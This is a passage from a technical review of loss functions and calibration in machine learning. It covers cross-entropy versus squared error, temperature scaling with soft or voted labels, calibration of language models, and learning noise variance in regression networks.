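*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why cross-entropy can do better than squared error. It proves that the mean absolute error of the predicted values gives a tighter bound than the mean-squared error on how far the agent's decisions are from the best possible ones, and that cross-entropy is better aligned with absolute error. In the paper's experiments, cross-entropy could beat squared error even with linear models, so the advantage doesn't always depend on how deep networks learn internal features.

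Later work has used the method more widely. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* trained large value networks with cross-entropy on more than 280 tasks, and *Start Classifying* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning of language models. *RN-D* (2026) extends it to the network that chooses actions. Such a network often draws each action from a Gaussian centred on its output, and if the variance is fixed, its training loss is a weighted squared error. The Gaussian noise model is true in this case because the agent adds the noise itself. *RN-D* still proposes choosing actions from discrete bins, on the hypothesis that networks use their capacity better when they classify.

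Replacing squared error with cross-entropy doesn't always help, however. *Is Value Functions Estimation with Classification Plug-and-play for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) tested this in three algorithms that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. On a simulated running task with data from random actions, their scores fell from 29.5 to 13.4, from 18.9 to 1.9 and from 28.2 to 10.0. Over five data sets for this task, cross-entropy scored lower in 11 of 15 comparisons. The largest of the four gains was from 52.8 to 55.4.

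## How does a wrong noise model affect calibration?

Even when a network predicts the conditional mean exactly, a wrong noise model can make its intervals too wide for some inputs, such as a camera's dark pixels, and too narrow for others, such as its bright pixels. Suppose half the inputs have Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and half have σ = 3. Mean-squared error assumes a single σ, and its maximum-likelihood estimate is √((1 + 9)/2) ≈ 2.24. The 95% interval is the prediction ± 4.38 for every input.

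| Stated interval | Coverage where σ = 1 | Coverage where σ = 3 | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 38% | 63% |
| 95% | 99.999% | 86% | 93% |
| 99% | 100% | 94.5% | 97% |

Someone who checked only the overall coverage of the 95% intervals would find 93% and might accept the model. Widening every interval to ± 4.93 would raise overall coverage to 95%, but coverage would still be 100% in one group and 90% in the other. The correct intervals, ± 1.96 and ± 5.88, cover 95% of each group and are narrower on average. More data wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of the shared standard deviation, 2.24, more precise.

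Negative log-likelihood, a proper scoring rule, does reveal the problem. On average, it is 0.26 nats per example higher with a single σ than with the two correct values. The usual remedy is a network that also predicts the noise variance for each input, but this has its own difficulties.

If a classifier is miscalibrated, its predicted probabilities must be wrong, because it has no separate noise variance that could be wrong instead. Two common causes are too little data and labels that don't represent what the user wants to predict.

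### Overconfidence with a correct noise model

Large networks are often overconfident. One network tested by Guo and colleagues in 2017 had an average confidence of 87% on photographs in 100 classes, but an accuracy of only 72%. A common explanation is that such networks are large enough to memorise their training labels. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that logistic regression, which has only one weight per input feature, is overconfident too. Their proof covers the case where the labels really do come from a logistic model and there are many more examples than weights.

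Suppose, for example, that the true log-odds of a "yes" are x₁, and a second feature x₂ has no effect. The features are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. By chance, the fitted model gives x₂ a weight of 0.5, so its log-odds are x₁ + 0.5x₂. It predicts a probability of 90% when this sum is 2.20. In those cases, part of the sum usually comes from x₂, so x₁ averages only 1.76, and the true frequency of "yes" is 84%. A weight of −0.5 would cause the same overconfidence, so the effects of positive and negative errors in the weight don't cancel.

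Bai and colleagues find that the gap between logistic regression's predicted probabilities and the true ones is roughly proportional to d/n when d/n is small, where d is the number of features and n is the number of examples. Their proof assumes Gaussian inputs and no penalty on large weights. Such a penalty generally reduces the gap. In simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, logistic regression was always overconfident, and the gap was larger with fewer examples.

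They also tested the result on real photographs. After fitting a logistic model to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images in five classes, they replaced the labels with random draws from the fitted model's probabilities and fitted the model again. This made the noise model exactly right, but the second fit was more overconfident than the first.

A correctly specified model can also be underconfident. Bai and colleagues showed this by replacing the logistic function with an S-shaped function they constructed, but the underconfidence was slight and appeared only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

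### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a way to correct a classifier after training. It divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(sₖ/T) / (the sum of exp(sⱼ/T) over all classes j)

The user chooses the temperature T by minimising cross-entropy on labelled examples held out from training. This T acts on the outputs of a finished network, unlike the temperature of a Bayesian posterior. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. At T = 2 the probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and at T = 0.5 they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Changing T does not change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

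Guo and colleagues proposed the method for neural networks in 2017. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) calls it the most widely deployed correction of its kind. The method works well against overconfidence from limited data. In the example with the unnecessary weight of 0.5, a temperature of about 1.3 nearly corrects the stated probability at every level.

Temperature scaling calibrates the network to whatever labels the user supplies. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 90% for blurred photographs that 70% of people call a cat. If the labels are individual people's answers, the best temperature for these photographs is 2.6, which lowers 90% to the correct 70%. If the labels are majority votes from a large panel, nearly every label is "cat", so the best temperature is close to zero and the network's probability approaches 100%.

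### When the held-out labels are votes

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, demonstrated the problem with simulated points in three clusters. Labels in the two outer clusters were certain. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators would choose one class and 30% another, so the majority-vote label was always the more popular class. They trained a small network on majority-vote labels and then applied temperature scaling, also using majority-vote labels.

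Temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) against the votes from 3.25% to 1.11%. But the ECE against individual answers, averaged over 100 random draws of one annotator's label per point, rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident. If the three clusters are equally common, a network that is always certain has an ECE of 10% against individual answers, and scaling brought this network close to that level. Two other standard corrections gave almost the same result.

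Temperature scaling with votes improved calibration somewhat on real data. Tao and colleagues fit the temperature on half of CIFAR-10H and half of ChaosNLI, then used the other halves to measure ECE against individual people's answers.

| Network and data | No scaling | Fitted to voted labels | Fitted to soft labels | Fitted to one random vote per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% | 1.45% |
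| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10H | 4.99% | 4.48% | 0.85% | 0.81% |
| RoBERTa-Large, ChaosNLI | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% | 2.82% |
| DeBERTa-v3, ChaosNLI | 35.97% | 11.63% | 3.45% | 3.20% |

Temperature scaling with voted labels helped here because the networks were overconfident even about those labels. For ResNet-50, voted labels gave a temperature of 2.03, which softened the predictions, but soft labels gave 3.18, which softened them more. One random vote per item worked as well as the full set of about 51 or 100 votes, as it should, because the expected loss is the same.

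A more flexible correction didn't make up for the wrong labels. Tao and colleagues tried one that combines all the logits using a matrix of fitted weights. For ResNet-50, it gave an ECE of 4.46% when fitted to votes, slightly worse than plain temperature scaling, and 1.25% when fitted to soft labels.

### Comparing vision and language

Dogah made a similar comparison using the Brier score. For each network, Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to soft labels, then measured how much the Brier score against people's answers differed between the two. The difference averaged 0.003 for three image networks on CIFAR-10H and 0.079 for three language networks on two parts of ChaosNLI. The soft-label temperature was about 1.3 times the single-label temperature for images and roughly 2.2 to 3.5 times for language.

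These figures don't show that the problem is generally worse for language than for vision, because ChaosNLI overrepresents disputed items and CIFAR-10H underrepresents them.

Voting alone does not seem to explain the language gap. Dogah fitted the single-label temperature on a separate validation set, but the soft-label temperature on ChaosNLI itself. For DistilBERT on the MNLI items, the single-label temperature gave an ECE of 0.241 against hard labels, and the soft-label temperature gave 0.041. If voting were the only problem, the single-label temperature should have given the lower ECE. Tao and colleagues avoid this difficulty by fitting both temperatures on the same items.

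Dogah also reports that the gap grows with model size on the SNLI items, from 0.045 to 0.053. But accuracy on those items fell from 75% for the smallest network to 53% for the largest, so size may not be the cause. On the MNLI items, the gap shrank with model size, but Dogah treats this result as inconclusive because accuracy was low.

### Training on soft labels

Soft labels can also be used in training, to teach the network which items people disagree about. Singh and colleagues found that small classifiers trained on soft labels came closer to people's answers than classifiers trained on votes. They state that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from those answers fell by 32% on average, but the reductions in their table average 20%: 32% for disputed CIFAR-10H images, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for judgments of politeness. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and hardly changed on the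 other two datasets.

Collecting more annotations also corrects some wrong labels, so an apparent benefit of soft labels could come from better majority choices instead. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects by training on the original labels, on the new majority choices and on soft labels. The table shows their results for LeNet, a small image network, on handwritten digits from MNIST, scored against the new annotations.

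| Training labels | Accuracy, disputed digits | Divergence from viewers' answers, disputed digits | Same divergence, unanimous digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 2.21 | 0.18 |
| New majority choice | 73.7% | 1.66 | 0.18 |
| Soft | 76.6% | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Correcting the majority choice improved the probabilities somewhat, but soft labels improved them much more, even with only about six annotators per image. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points on the disputed digits.

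### Why label smoothing is no substitute

Label smoothing makes labels soft without asking anyone. It replaces a one-hot label y with

(1 − α) × y + α/K

where K is the number of classes and α is a constant that the user chooses. With α = 0.3 and three classes, the recorded class gets 0.8 and each of the others gets 0.1.

Label smoothing assumes the same uncertainty for every item. With two classes, α = 0.6 would give a blurred photograph voted "cat" the correct probability of 0.7, but it would also give 0.7 to a sharp photograph that everyone calls a cat.

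In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) tested whether this matters in practice by training a language network on 2,179 ChaosNLI items with voted labels, five strengths of smoothing, or soft labels from 100 annotators. One measure was the correlation across items between the entropy of the network's prediction and the entropy of people's answers, which shows whether the network is unsure about the same items as people.

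The correlation was 0.487 with voted labels, between 0.446 and 0.489 with smoothing, and 0.643 with soft labels. Smoothing did bring the predictions closer to people's answers on average. At the best strength, it reduced the divergence from 0.226 to 0.175, compared with 0.136 for soft labels. On the third of items with the most disagreement, smoothing with α = 0.5 had a lower divergence than soft labels (0.143 versus 0.167), but on the third with the least disagreement its divergence was much higher (0.265 versus 0.121).

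Tao and colleagues smoothed voted labels by an amount computed from the network's own average confidence, then fitted a temperature to them. This reduced ECE from 4.29% to 1.57% for ResNet-50 and from 10.55% to 4.16% for RoBERTa-Large, even though they used no data on disagreement. The method works because a single smoothing constant can correct the average level of confidence, which is mostly what ECE measures, but the constant doesn't indicate which items are ambiguous.

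The number of annotators needed depends on the purpose. In Kohli's experiments, about 10 per item gave most of the improvement in divergence, while the entropy correlation needed 20 to 50.

### Is there a right label to be calibrated to?

Kohli's soft-label network was worse calibrated than the one trained on votes by the usual measure, ECE against voted labels (0.098 compared with 0.036). If people split 62%, 25% and 13% over three answers, a network that outputs exactly these probabilities looks underconfident, because the vote always goes to the first answer.

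Baan and colleagues argued in 2022 that ECE is ill-defined when people genuinely disagree, because there is no single correct label to compare with. Tao and colleagues keep ECE but draw the label from a random annotator. ECE is then well defined because it compares the network's confidence with the chance that one person would agree with its prediction. It still considers only the top class, and errors on individual items can still cancel. For example, if everyone agrees with the network on half the items and 60% of people agree with it on the rest, a network that states 80% for every item has an ECE of zero.

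In Tao and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, the lowest ECE, 0.72%, came from isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with a value from a rising step function. But its Brier score was 0.115, worse than the 0.112 from temperature scaling with votes. A proper scoring rule against the soft labels is therefore a better test of the whole distribution than ECE.

People's answers aren't always the right target for calibration either. Suppose doctors mark 10% of healthy scans as ill and miss 20% of the ill ones. Among scans with a true 95% chance of illness, they would mark 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 76.5% as ill. Calibrating to their answers would lower a correct prediction of 95% to 76.5%. The doctors disagree here because some of them are wrong about whether the patient is ill, which is what the patient needs to know.

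*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) undoes this effect with the annotators' error rates. If a is the chance that an annotator marks a healthy scan as ill, and b the chance that they mark an ill scan as ill, the method replaces each mark A, coded 1 for ill and 0 for healthy, with (A − a)/(b − a). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, marks that average 0.765 are replaced by values that average (0.765 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.95, the true rate of illness. When a and b are unknown, the method estimates them from several people's marks, assuming that the annotators' errors are independent once the true class is known. This assumption would fail if some scans are hard for everyone.

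In a test with simulated annotators on income data, temperature scaling with the averaged annotations raised expected calibration error (ECE) against the original labels from 6.6% to 12.2%. Temperature scaling with the corrected labels lowered ECE to 3.0%. On one of four data sets, however, corrected temperature scaling was still worse than leaving the predictions alone.

Before calibrating a classifier, the user has to decide whether its probabilities should describe a panel's vote, one person's answer or an underlying fact. The user can't decide this from the data alone, because a 70% share of "cat" labels could reflect an ambiguous picture or careless annotators.

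### Are language models calibrated?

Language models trained only to predict the next token are often well calibrated when they answer questions directly. For a multiple-choice question, the next token is the whole answer, so the probabilities of A, B, C and D can be compared with how often each is right. Calibration is harder to measure on open questions, because different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can have the same meaning.

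In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on mathematics and factual questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the models with no further training, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence.

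Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule. If a model gives its top answers a probability of 70% but only 60% of them are right, lowering that probability to 60% would therefore reduce its average loss. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They then assume that training makes such adjustments if they are easy to learn, which is plausible but not proved.

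To make the adjustment, the model must predict the distribution of its answers before it writes the first token. This is difficult if the answer depends on a long calculation. When the pretrained models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On simple problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but the samples were also spread over many other answers.

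A well-calibrated language model can still make false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that cross-entropy training leads to both calibration and errors, and that a model that never erred could not be calibrated by the paper's definition.

### What further training does

Developers usually train a pretrained model further to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that this further training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. The change of loss is a likely reason. If the model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, maximising the average reward is the same as minimising 1 − p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. Like absolute error in a rain forecast, this isn't a proper scoring rule, and the model does best by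 always giving the answer most likely to be right. If "I don't know" also scores 0, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know".

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model: the original, one further trained on example answers with cross-entropy, and one also trained on people's preferences between answers. The first two were better calibrated than the third, which supports the idea that the loss matters more for calibration than whether the model was trained further.

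Leng and colleagues found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct (cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026).

Some evidence seems to contradict the finding that pretrained models are well calibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found ECE above 0.3 on mathematics for every "base" model it tested, and the models became more overconfident after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. "Base" may mean only the model before that reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect calibration to fail on mathematics with written reasoning, although their pretrained models were underconfident in that setting.

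### Correct answers, human answers and random numbers

A language model can be calibrated in one sense and not in another. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of miscalibration. A model's confidence may not match how often it is right, its samples may not follow a requested distribution, its outputs may cover too few of the valid responses, or its estimates of its own competence may be wrong.

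Cross-entropy rewards a model for matching the text that follows a prompt. Suppose people who are asked for a random number from 1 to 10 choose 7 far more often than the others. A model calibrated to their text would also choose 7 far more often, although a uniformly random choice would give each number a 10% chance.

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, most of them already trained to follow instructions, to draw numbers from stated distributions such as a Poisson with mean 4. The samples often matched the target distribution poorly. Further training on other distributions typically reduced the error by a factor of two to four, though it sometimes made the models worse at arithmetic. Training on single numbers drawn from the target distributions worked about as well as training on the full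 target probabilities, but took roughly ten times as many steps.

Good calibration also doesn't ensure that a model matches the range of human opinion. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that if 60% of people choose an answer, a model that gives it with full confidence has no calibration error against the majority label. That model still assigns no probability to the answers the other 40% chose.

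Further training usually makes this match worse. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that, on every task it tested, instruction-tuned models were further than pretrained ones from the target distributions, which were mostly distributions of human responses. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), the pretrained model predicted human behaviour better in almost every direct comparison. But for one family of models, *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) found that further training improved the match to one opinion survey and worsened it for two others.

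Calibration on the next token of human text also doesn't guarantee calibration over a long text that the model writes itself. The model learns to predict each token from words that a person wrote, but when it generates text, it predicts from its own words, including any mistakes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares the entropy of a model's predictions on its own text with its average loss on human text. The two should be about equal if errors don't accumulate. The loss per token stayed stable through human text, but the entropy rose as the models wrote more. On encyclopedia articles and stories, it rose at similar rates in larger and smaller models. Instruction tuning and lower sampling temperatures reduced the entropy but raised the loss on human text.

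## Does it help to let the network learn its own noise?

A network that predicts its own noise variance usually gives better intervals than one with a constant variance, and sometimes better predictions too. But it is harder to train, because the network can treat a pattern it hasn't learned yet as noise, or fit the training points so closely that the predicted variance shrinks towards zero.

### A second output for the variance

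Nix and Weigend (1994), in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, added a second output to an ordinary regression network. Write m for the predicted mean at an input x, and v for the predicted variance, which an exponential function keeps positive. The loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood without its constant, but v now depends on x:

½ log v + (y − m)² / (2v)

A larger v makes the second term smaller and the first term larger. The slopes are

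with respect to m: (m − y) / v

with respect to v: (v − (y − m)²) / (2v²)

The slope for v is zero when v equals the squared error, so the squared errors act as training targets for the variance.

This loss doesn't need Gaussian noise to find the right mean and variance. Let μ and V be the true mean and variance of y among all cases that share one x. The average loss over those cases is

½ log v + (V + (μ − m)²) / (2v)

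which is lowest at m = μ and v = V, whatever the shape of the noise. For the clinic's exponential waiting times, a flexible network would find the correct mean and variance, but its 95% interval would still include negative waits, because the interval depends on the Gaussian shape.

Nix and Weigend tested the method on a curve with known noise, whose standard deviation ranged from 0.14 to 1.01. They trained on 1,000 points and evaluated on 100,000 more. Of the new points, 67.0% fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, close to the Gaussian figures of 68.3% and 95.4%. The predicted mean also improved. Its squared error, as a share of the target's total variance, fell from 0.593 to 0.570, compared with 0.563 for the true curve. It improved because dividing by v gives noisy points less weight, as in weighted least squares.

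If the network's predicted mean m can't reach the true mean μ, the best predicted variance v is V + (μ − m)², where V is the true noise variance. The learned "noise" therefore includes the network's own error. In a second test, on measurements of a laser's intensity, the only noise was rounding error of at most 0.5, but the predicted standard deviation rose as high as 6.92 where the network predicted poorly.

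### How a poor fit comes to look like noise

Dividing by v hinders learning early in training. Where the network hasn't learned the curve yet, the errors are large, so v grows to match them. A large v then shrinks every later correction to m.

Nix and Weigend warned about this and trained in three phases to avoid it. They first trained only the mean, with squared error, on half of the data. They then froze the mean and trained the variance on the squared errors in the other half, because errors on data the network has already fitted can be misleadingly small. Finally, they trained all the parameters together on a new split.

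Minimising the full loss directly later became the standard method. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed how badly this can fail. Their data followed a sine curve with almost no noise:

y = 0.4 sin(2πx) + Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01

A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates, while one trained with the mean-variance loss still fit poorly after ten million. Changing the optimiser or the architecture didn't remove the problem, although larger networks and learning rates tended to improve the fit.

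The correct curve minimises the loss, but training gets stuck before reaching it. The network first learns roughly the best straight line, and v grows to match the errors around it. The sine curve runs above the line in some places and below it in others, so the corrections largely cancel and the line bends little. When one end of the curve starts to fit, v falls there and those examples gain weight.

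If v equals the squared error, the slope with respect to m has size 1/|error|. An example with an error of 0.01 has a slope of 100, and one with an error of 0.4 has a slope of 2.5. Under squared error, the slopes would be 0.01 and 0.4. Seitzer and colleagues calculated that this weighting was equivalent to drawing a badly fitted example with probability 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under uniform sampling.

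Giving high-error examples less weight is correct if their errors are noise, but harmful if the network could still learn to predict them. In a simulated task about how objects slide, the network assigned high variance to a fraction of the examples and largely ignored them. Seitzer and colleagues found that these were the most important examples, because they captured physical interactions.

### β-NLL

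Seitzer and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each example's loss by v^β, where β is a number between 0 and 1. They treat this factor as a constant when computing slopes, an operation called a stop-gradient. The slopes become

with respect to m: (m − y) / v^(1 − β)

with respect to v: (v − (y − m)²) / (2v^(2 − β))

At β = 0 this is the ordinary mean-variance loss. At β = 1 the slope for m no longer depends on the variance, so the mean trains exactly as it would with squared error, while the network still learns v. For a flexible network, the slopes for m and v both average zero at the true mean and variance for any β.

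The stop-gradient is essential because, without it, the loss at β = 1 would be ½ v log v + (y − m)²/2, which is lowest at v = 0.37 whatever the data are.

The table shows the size of the slope for m when v equals the squared error.

| Error | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 |

At β = 0.5, well-fitted and badly fitted examples have equally large slopes. This setting also keeps most of the benefit of weighting when the noise is real. For the earlier pair of instruments with standard deviations of 1 and 10, β = 0.5 needs 1.67 times as much data as the ideal weights, while squared error needs about 25 times as much.

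With β = 0.5, the network fitted the sine curve without difficulty. On a simulated robot arm, the root-mean-squared error in predicting an object's movement was 0.00163 with β = 0, 0.00096 with β = 0.5 and 0.00103 with plain squared error.

Other results were less favourable. Plain squared error was the best, or statistically tied with the best, at predicting the mean on all 12 standard tabular datasets. The same was true of β = 0.5 on seven datasets and β = 0 on five. When Seitzer and colleagues predicted depth from photographs, moving from β = 0 to β = 0.5 improved the root-mean-squared error of the mean from 0.385 to 0.379, but it made the description of the spread worse, and the average log-likelihood fell from −4.52 to −7.50.

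### Other ways to protect the mean

A stricter approach is to train the mean with squared error and stop the variance from affecting it at all. The "faithful" method of Stirn and colleagues (2023) does this by blocking the variance loss from changing the layers that both outputs share. *CAAL* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lets the variance loss change the shared layers, but with a weight of 0.1, so that information about the noise can still shape what the network learns.

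Another option is to change what the network outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses a method from Immer and colleagues, in which the network predicts

η₁ = m/v and η₂ = −1/(2v)

instead of m and v. Rewriting the loss in these terms gives a slope with respect to η₁ of m − y, with no division by the variance. And because m = vη₁, the same step in η₁ moves the mean further where v is large.

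Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, reverse the usual weighting and give more weight to examples with a large predicted standard deviation. They work on data in which some target values are rare, such as photographs of very old people. Their weight on the squared error is

1 + w(y) × √v

where w(y) is larger for rarer targets, and a stop-gradient again keeps this weight from affecting v. On one collection of faces, the average error for the rarest ages fell from 13.4 years with squared error to 10.8 with the new losses, and to 9.9 after they added a further loss on the network's internal features. For common ages it rose slightly, from 6.7 to 7.0. An older method that only reweights by rarity reached 11.5 on the rarest ages, so much of the gain may come from w(y) rather than from the learned variance.

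Because w(y) depends on the target, minimizing this loss no longer gives the conditional mean. Suppose that 90% of the people who look a certain way are 40 and the other 10% are 80. Their mean age is 44. If each 80-year-old has nine times the weight of a 40-year-old, the best prediction is 60. That may suit a user who cares equally about every age, but it is 16 years too high on average for these people.

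The results also depend on how much of the network the two outputs share. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025) compared three designs, each trained 60 times, for predicting how much a radio signal weakens on its way to a receiver. The average negative log-likelihood on validation data was 3.37 for a shared network and 3.46 for two separate ones. The standard deviation between runs was 0.02 for the shared network and 0.21 for the separate ones, so sharing mainly made training more reliable.

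### When the likelihood becomes infinite

A very flexible network has the opposite problem. If m passes exactly through a training point, the loss there is ½ log v, which falls without limit as v approaches zero. It is −4.6 at v = 0.0001 and −9.2 at v = 0.00000001. With a learned variance, the likelihood can become infinite when the network passes through just one point, whereas with a constant variance the network would have to pass through all of them.

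The loss on new data can then be very large. If v is 0.0001 and the prediction for a new example is off by 1, the loss is about 5,000. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem on the training data, because a class probability can't exceed 1, so the loss can't go below zero. Other proper scoring rules for numbers, such as the continuous ranked probability score, also can't go below zero.

Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, analysed this collapse mathematically. They replaced the network with two smooth functions, one for the mean and one for the precision, 1/v, and added penalties on how steeply each function changes. Without penalties, the problem has no finite solution, and penalising only one of the functions doesn't help:

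- If only the precision has a penalty, the mean can pass through all the data. A constant precision is not steep, so it can then grow without limit.
- If only the mean has a penalty, it can still pass through a single training point at a finite cost, and the precision can grow without limit there.

The outcome depends heavily on the strengths of the two penalties. A strong penalty on the mean gives a nearly flat prediction and a large variance, so real patterns count as noise. If the penalty is weak, the mean follows the noise. Wong-Toi and colleagues found a fairly narrow range in between where the model separated pattern from noise, with a sharp boundary in places. Results also varied substantially between repeated runs. Their analysis reduces the search for good penalties from two dimensions to one, which takes much less computation but still requires a search.

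A simpler precaution is to set a minimum for v. Nix and Weigend did this for the laser data, where they knew the size of the rounding error. For most data, nobody knows the right minimum.

### Estimating the variance after training

In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) fit the mean first, then keep it fixed while they fit the variance on data that wasn't used to train the network. This resembles Nix and Weigend's second phase, but it uses a deep network and skips the final joint training.

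The method starts with a finished network trained on squared error. For each layer, it takes a weighted sum of the layer's values, makes the sum positive, and uses it as v. It fits the weights by minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood on the held-out examples. The final prediction averages the resulting Gaussians, which share one mean but have different variances.

They use the earlier layers because the last layer may have lost the information needed to predict the noise. Suppose the mean of y depends only on x₁ and its variance only on x₂. Training with squared error doesn't push the network to keep information about x₂ in its last layer. In their tests, the last layer usually still contained the information, but no longer in a form that a weighted sum could use. Replacing the weighted sum with a small network closed the gap fully on 10 of 13 tasks, but only when the penalty on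 its weights was well chosen.

The table compares the methods on three tasks: predicting a molecule's energy, a person's age from a photograph, and house prices in California. It shows each method's negative log-likelihood on test data (lower is better). For every method except the new one, Jordahn and colleagues first multiplied all the variances by one constant, chosen on the held-out data.

| Method | Molecular energy | Age | House prices |
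|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | −2.85 | 3.43 | 0.663 |
| Ordinary mean-variance loss | −2.93 | 3.37 | 0.546 |
| Immer and colleagues' outputs | −2.98 | 3.41 | 0.596 |
| β-NLL | −2.86 | 3.32 | 0.434 |
| Faithful | −2.32 | 3.60 | 0.494 |
| Variance fitted afterwards | −3.46 | 3.25 | 0.519 |

Fitting the variance afterwards worked best on the first two tasks, and β-NLL worked best on house prices. The faithful method did worse than a constant variance on two of the three tasks, perhaps because it has to predict the variance from features learned only for the mean.

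The single constant improved the ordinary mean-variance network's score on ages from 27.4 to 3.37 in Jordahn and colleagues' tests. Before the correction, the network's variances had collapsed, although they often still ranked the examples correctly from least to most noisy. It therefore helps to set aside some data to correct the scale when training such a network.

Large models benefit too, because they don't need to be retrained. Jordahn and colleagues fitted variances to UMA, a chemistry model trained on more than 100 million molecules, using 10,000 held-out molecules. The negative log-likelihood fell from 0.290 with a constant variance to −1.36. In a separate test with a smaller model, fitting the variance on as few as 200 held-out examples beat the networks that had learned it during training.

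Jordahn and colleagues mostly didn't see the failure that Seitzer and colleagues described. All their methods predicted the mean about equally well when training continued until the mean stopped improving on held-out data. They suspect that earlier researchers stopped training according to the likelihood, which can get worse while the mean is still improving. Stopping too early can't explain the failure on the sine curve, which persisted after ten million updates. Network size is a likelier explanation for the different results, since larger networks also did better on the sine curve. In today's large networks, the mean therefore seems less likely to get stuck than the 2022 paper suggests, but the variance is more likely to collapse.

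### Can learning the noise improve the prediction itself?

Whether learned weights make the predicted mean more accurate in practice depends on the data.

Cataldo (2026), in *Halo*, added a scale output to three existing networks that forecast electricity prices. Two had used squared error, so Cataldo switched them to a Gaussian with β-NLL at β = 0.5. The third had used absolute error, so Cataldo gave it a Laplace distribution with a learned width. Across five markets and two measures of error, the forecasts improved in 28 of 30 comparisons. The average squared error fell by 2.6%, 3.7% and 16.5% for the three networks.

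Cataldo also searched for new training settings for the modified networks, which might have given them an advantage. But one network did just as well with its original settings, so the search doesn't explain its gain.

Stirn and colleagues had found the opposite in 2023, when learning the variance made the predicted mean less accurate in four networks. Cataldo notes that those networks were much smaller and didn't forecast time series. In Jordahn and colleagues' tests, the ordinary mean-variance loss reduced the average error on California house prices from 0.308 to 0.291 but increased it on molecular energy from 5.64 to 5.89. Learning the variance should help most when the noise differs greatly between inputs, but there is no published rule for predicting when it will help.

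### Other output distributions

Learning the variance does not remove the assumption that the noise is Gaussian. Averaged over Jordahn and colleagues' 13 tasks, the 80% intervals from β-NLL contained 88.5% of the targets, while the 99% intervals contained only 98.0%. We would expect heavy-tailed errors to make the 80% intervals too wide and the 99% intervals too narrow, as they are here. Mistakes in the predicted variances would produce the same pattern, much as misstated laboratory uncertainties do.

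A Student-t distribution with a learned width allows for such tails. On the robot arm, Seitzer and colleagues measured a log-likelihood of 30.4 with Student-t noise and 24.7 with β-NLL at β = 0.5, but the root-mean-squared error was also higher with Student-t noise, at 0.00117 versus 0.00096. The Student-t distribution is also symmetric with a single peak, so if the noise is skewed, the fitted centre may not be the conditional mean, which a Gaussian would find.

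For inputs with several distinct answers, Bishop proposed mixture density networks in 1994. The network outputs several Gaussians and a probability for each:

p(y | x) = w₁ × N(y; m₁, v₁) + w₂ × N(y; m₂, v₂) + …

Here N(y; m, v) is the Gaussian density with mean m and variance v, and the weights w₁, w₂, … come from a softmax. Suppose a target is close to −1 or +1 with equal chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. The best single Gaussian is centred at 0 and has an average negative log-likelihood of 1.42. A mixture of two Gaussians lowers this to −0.19 and puts almost no probability near 0.

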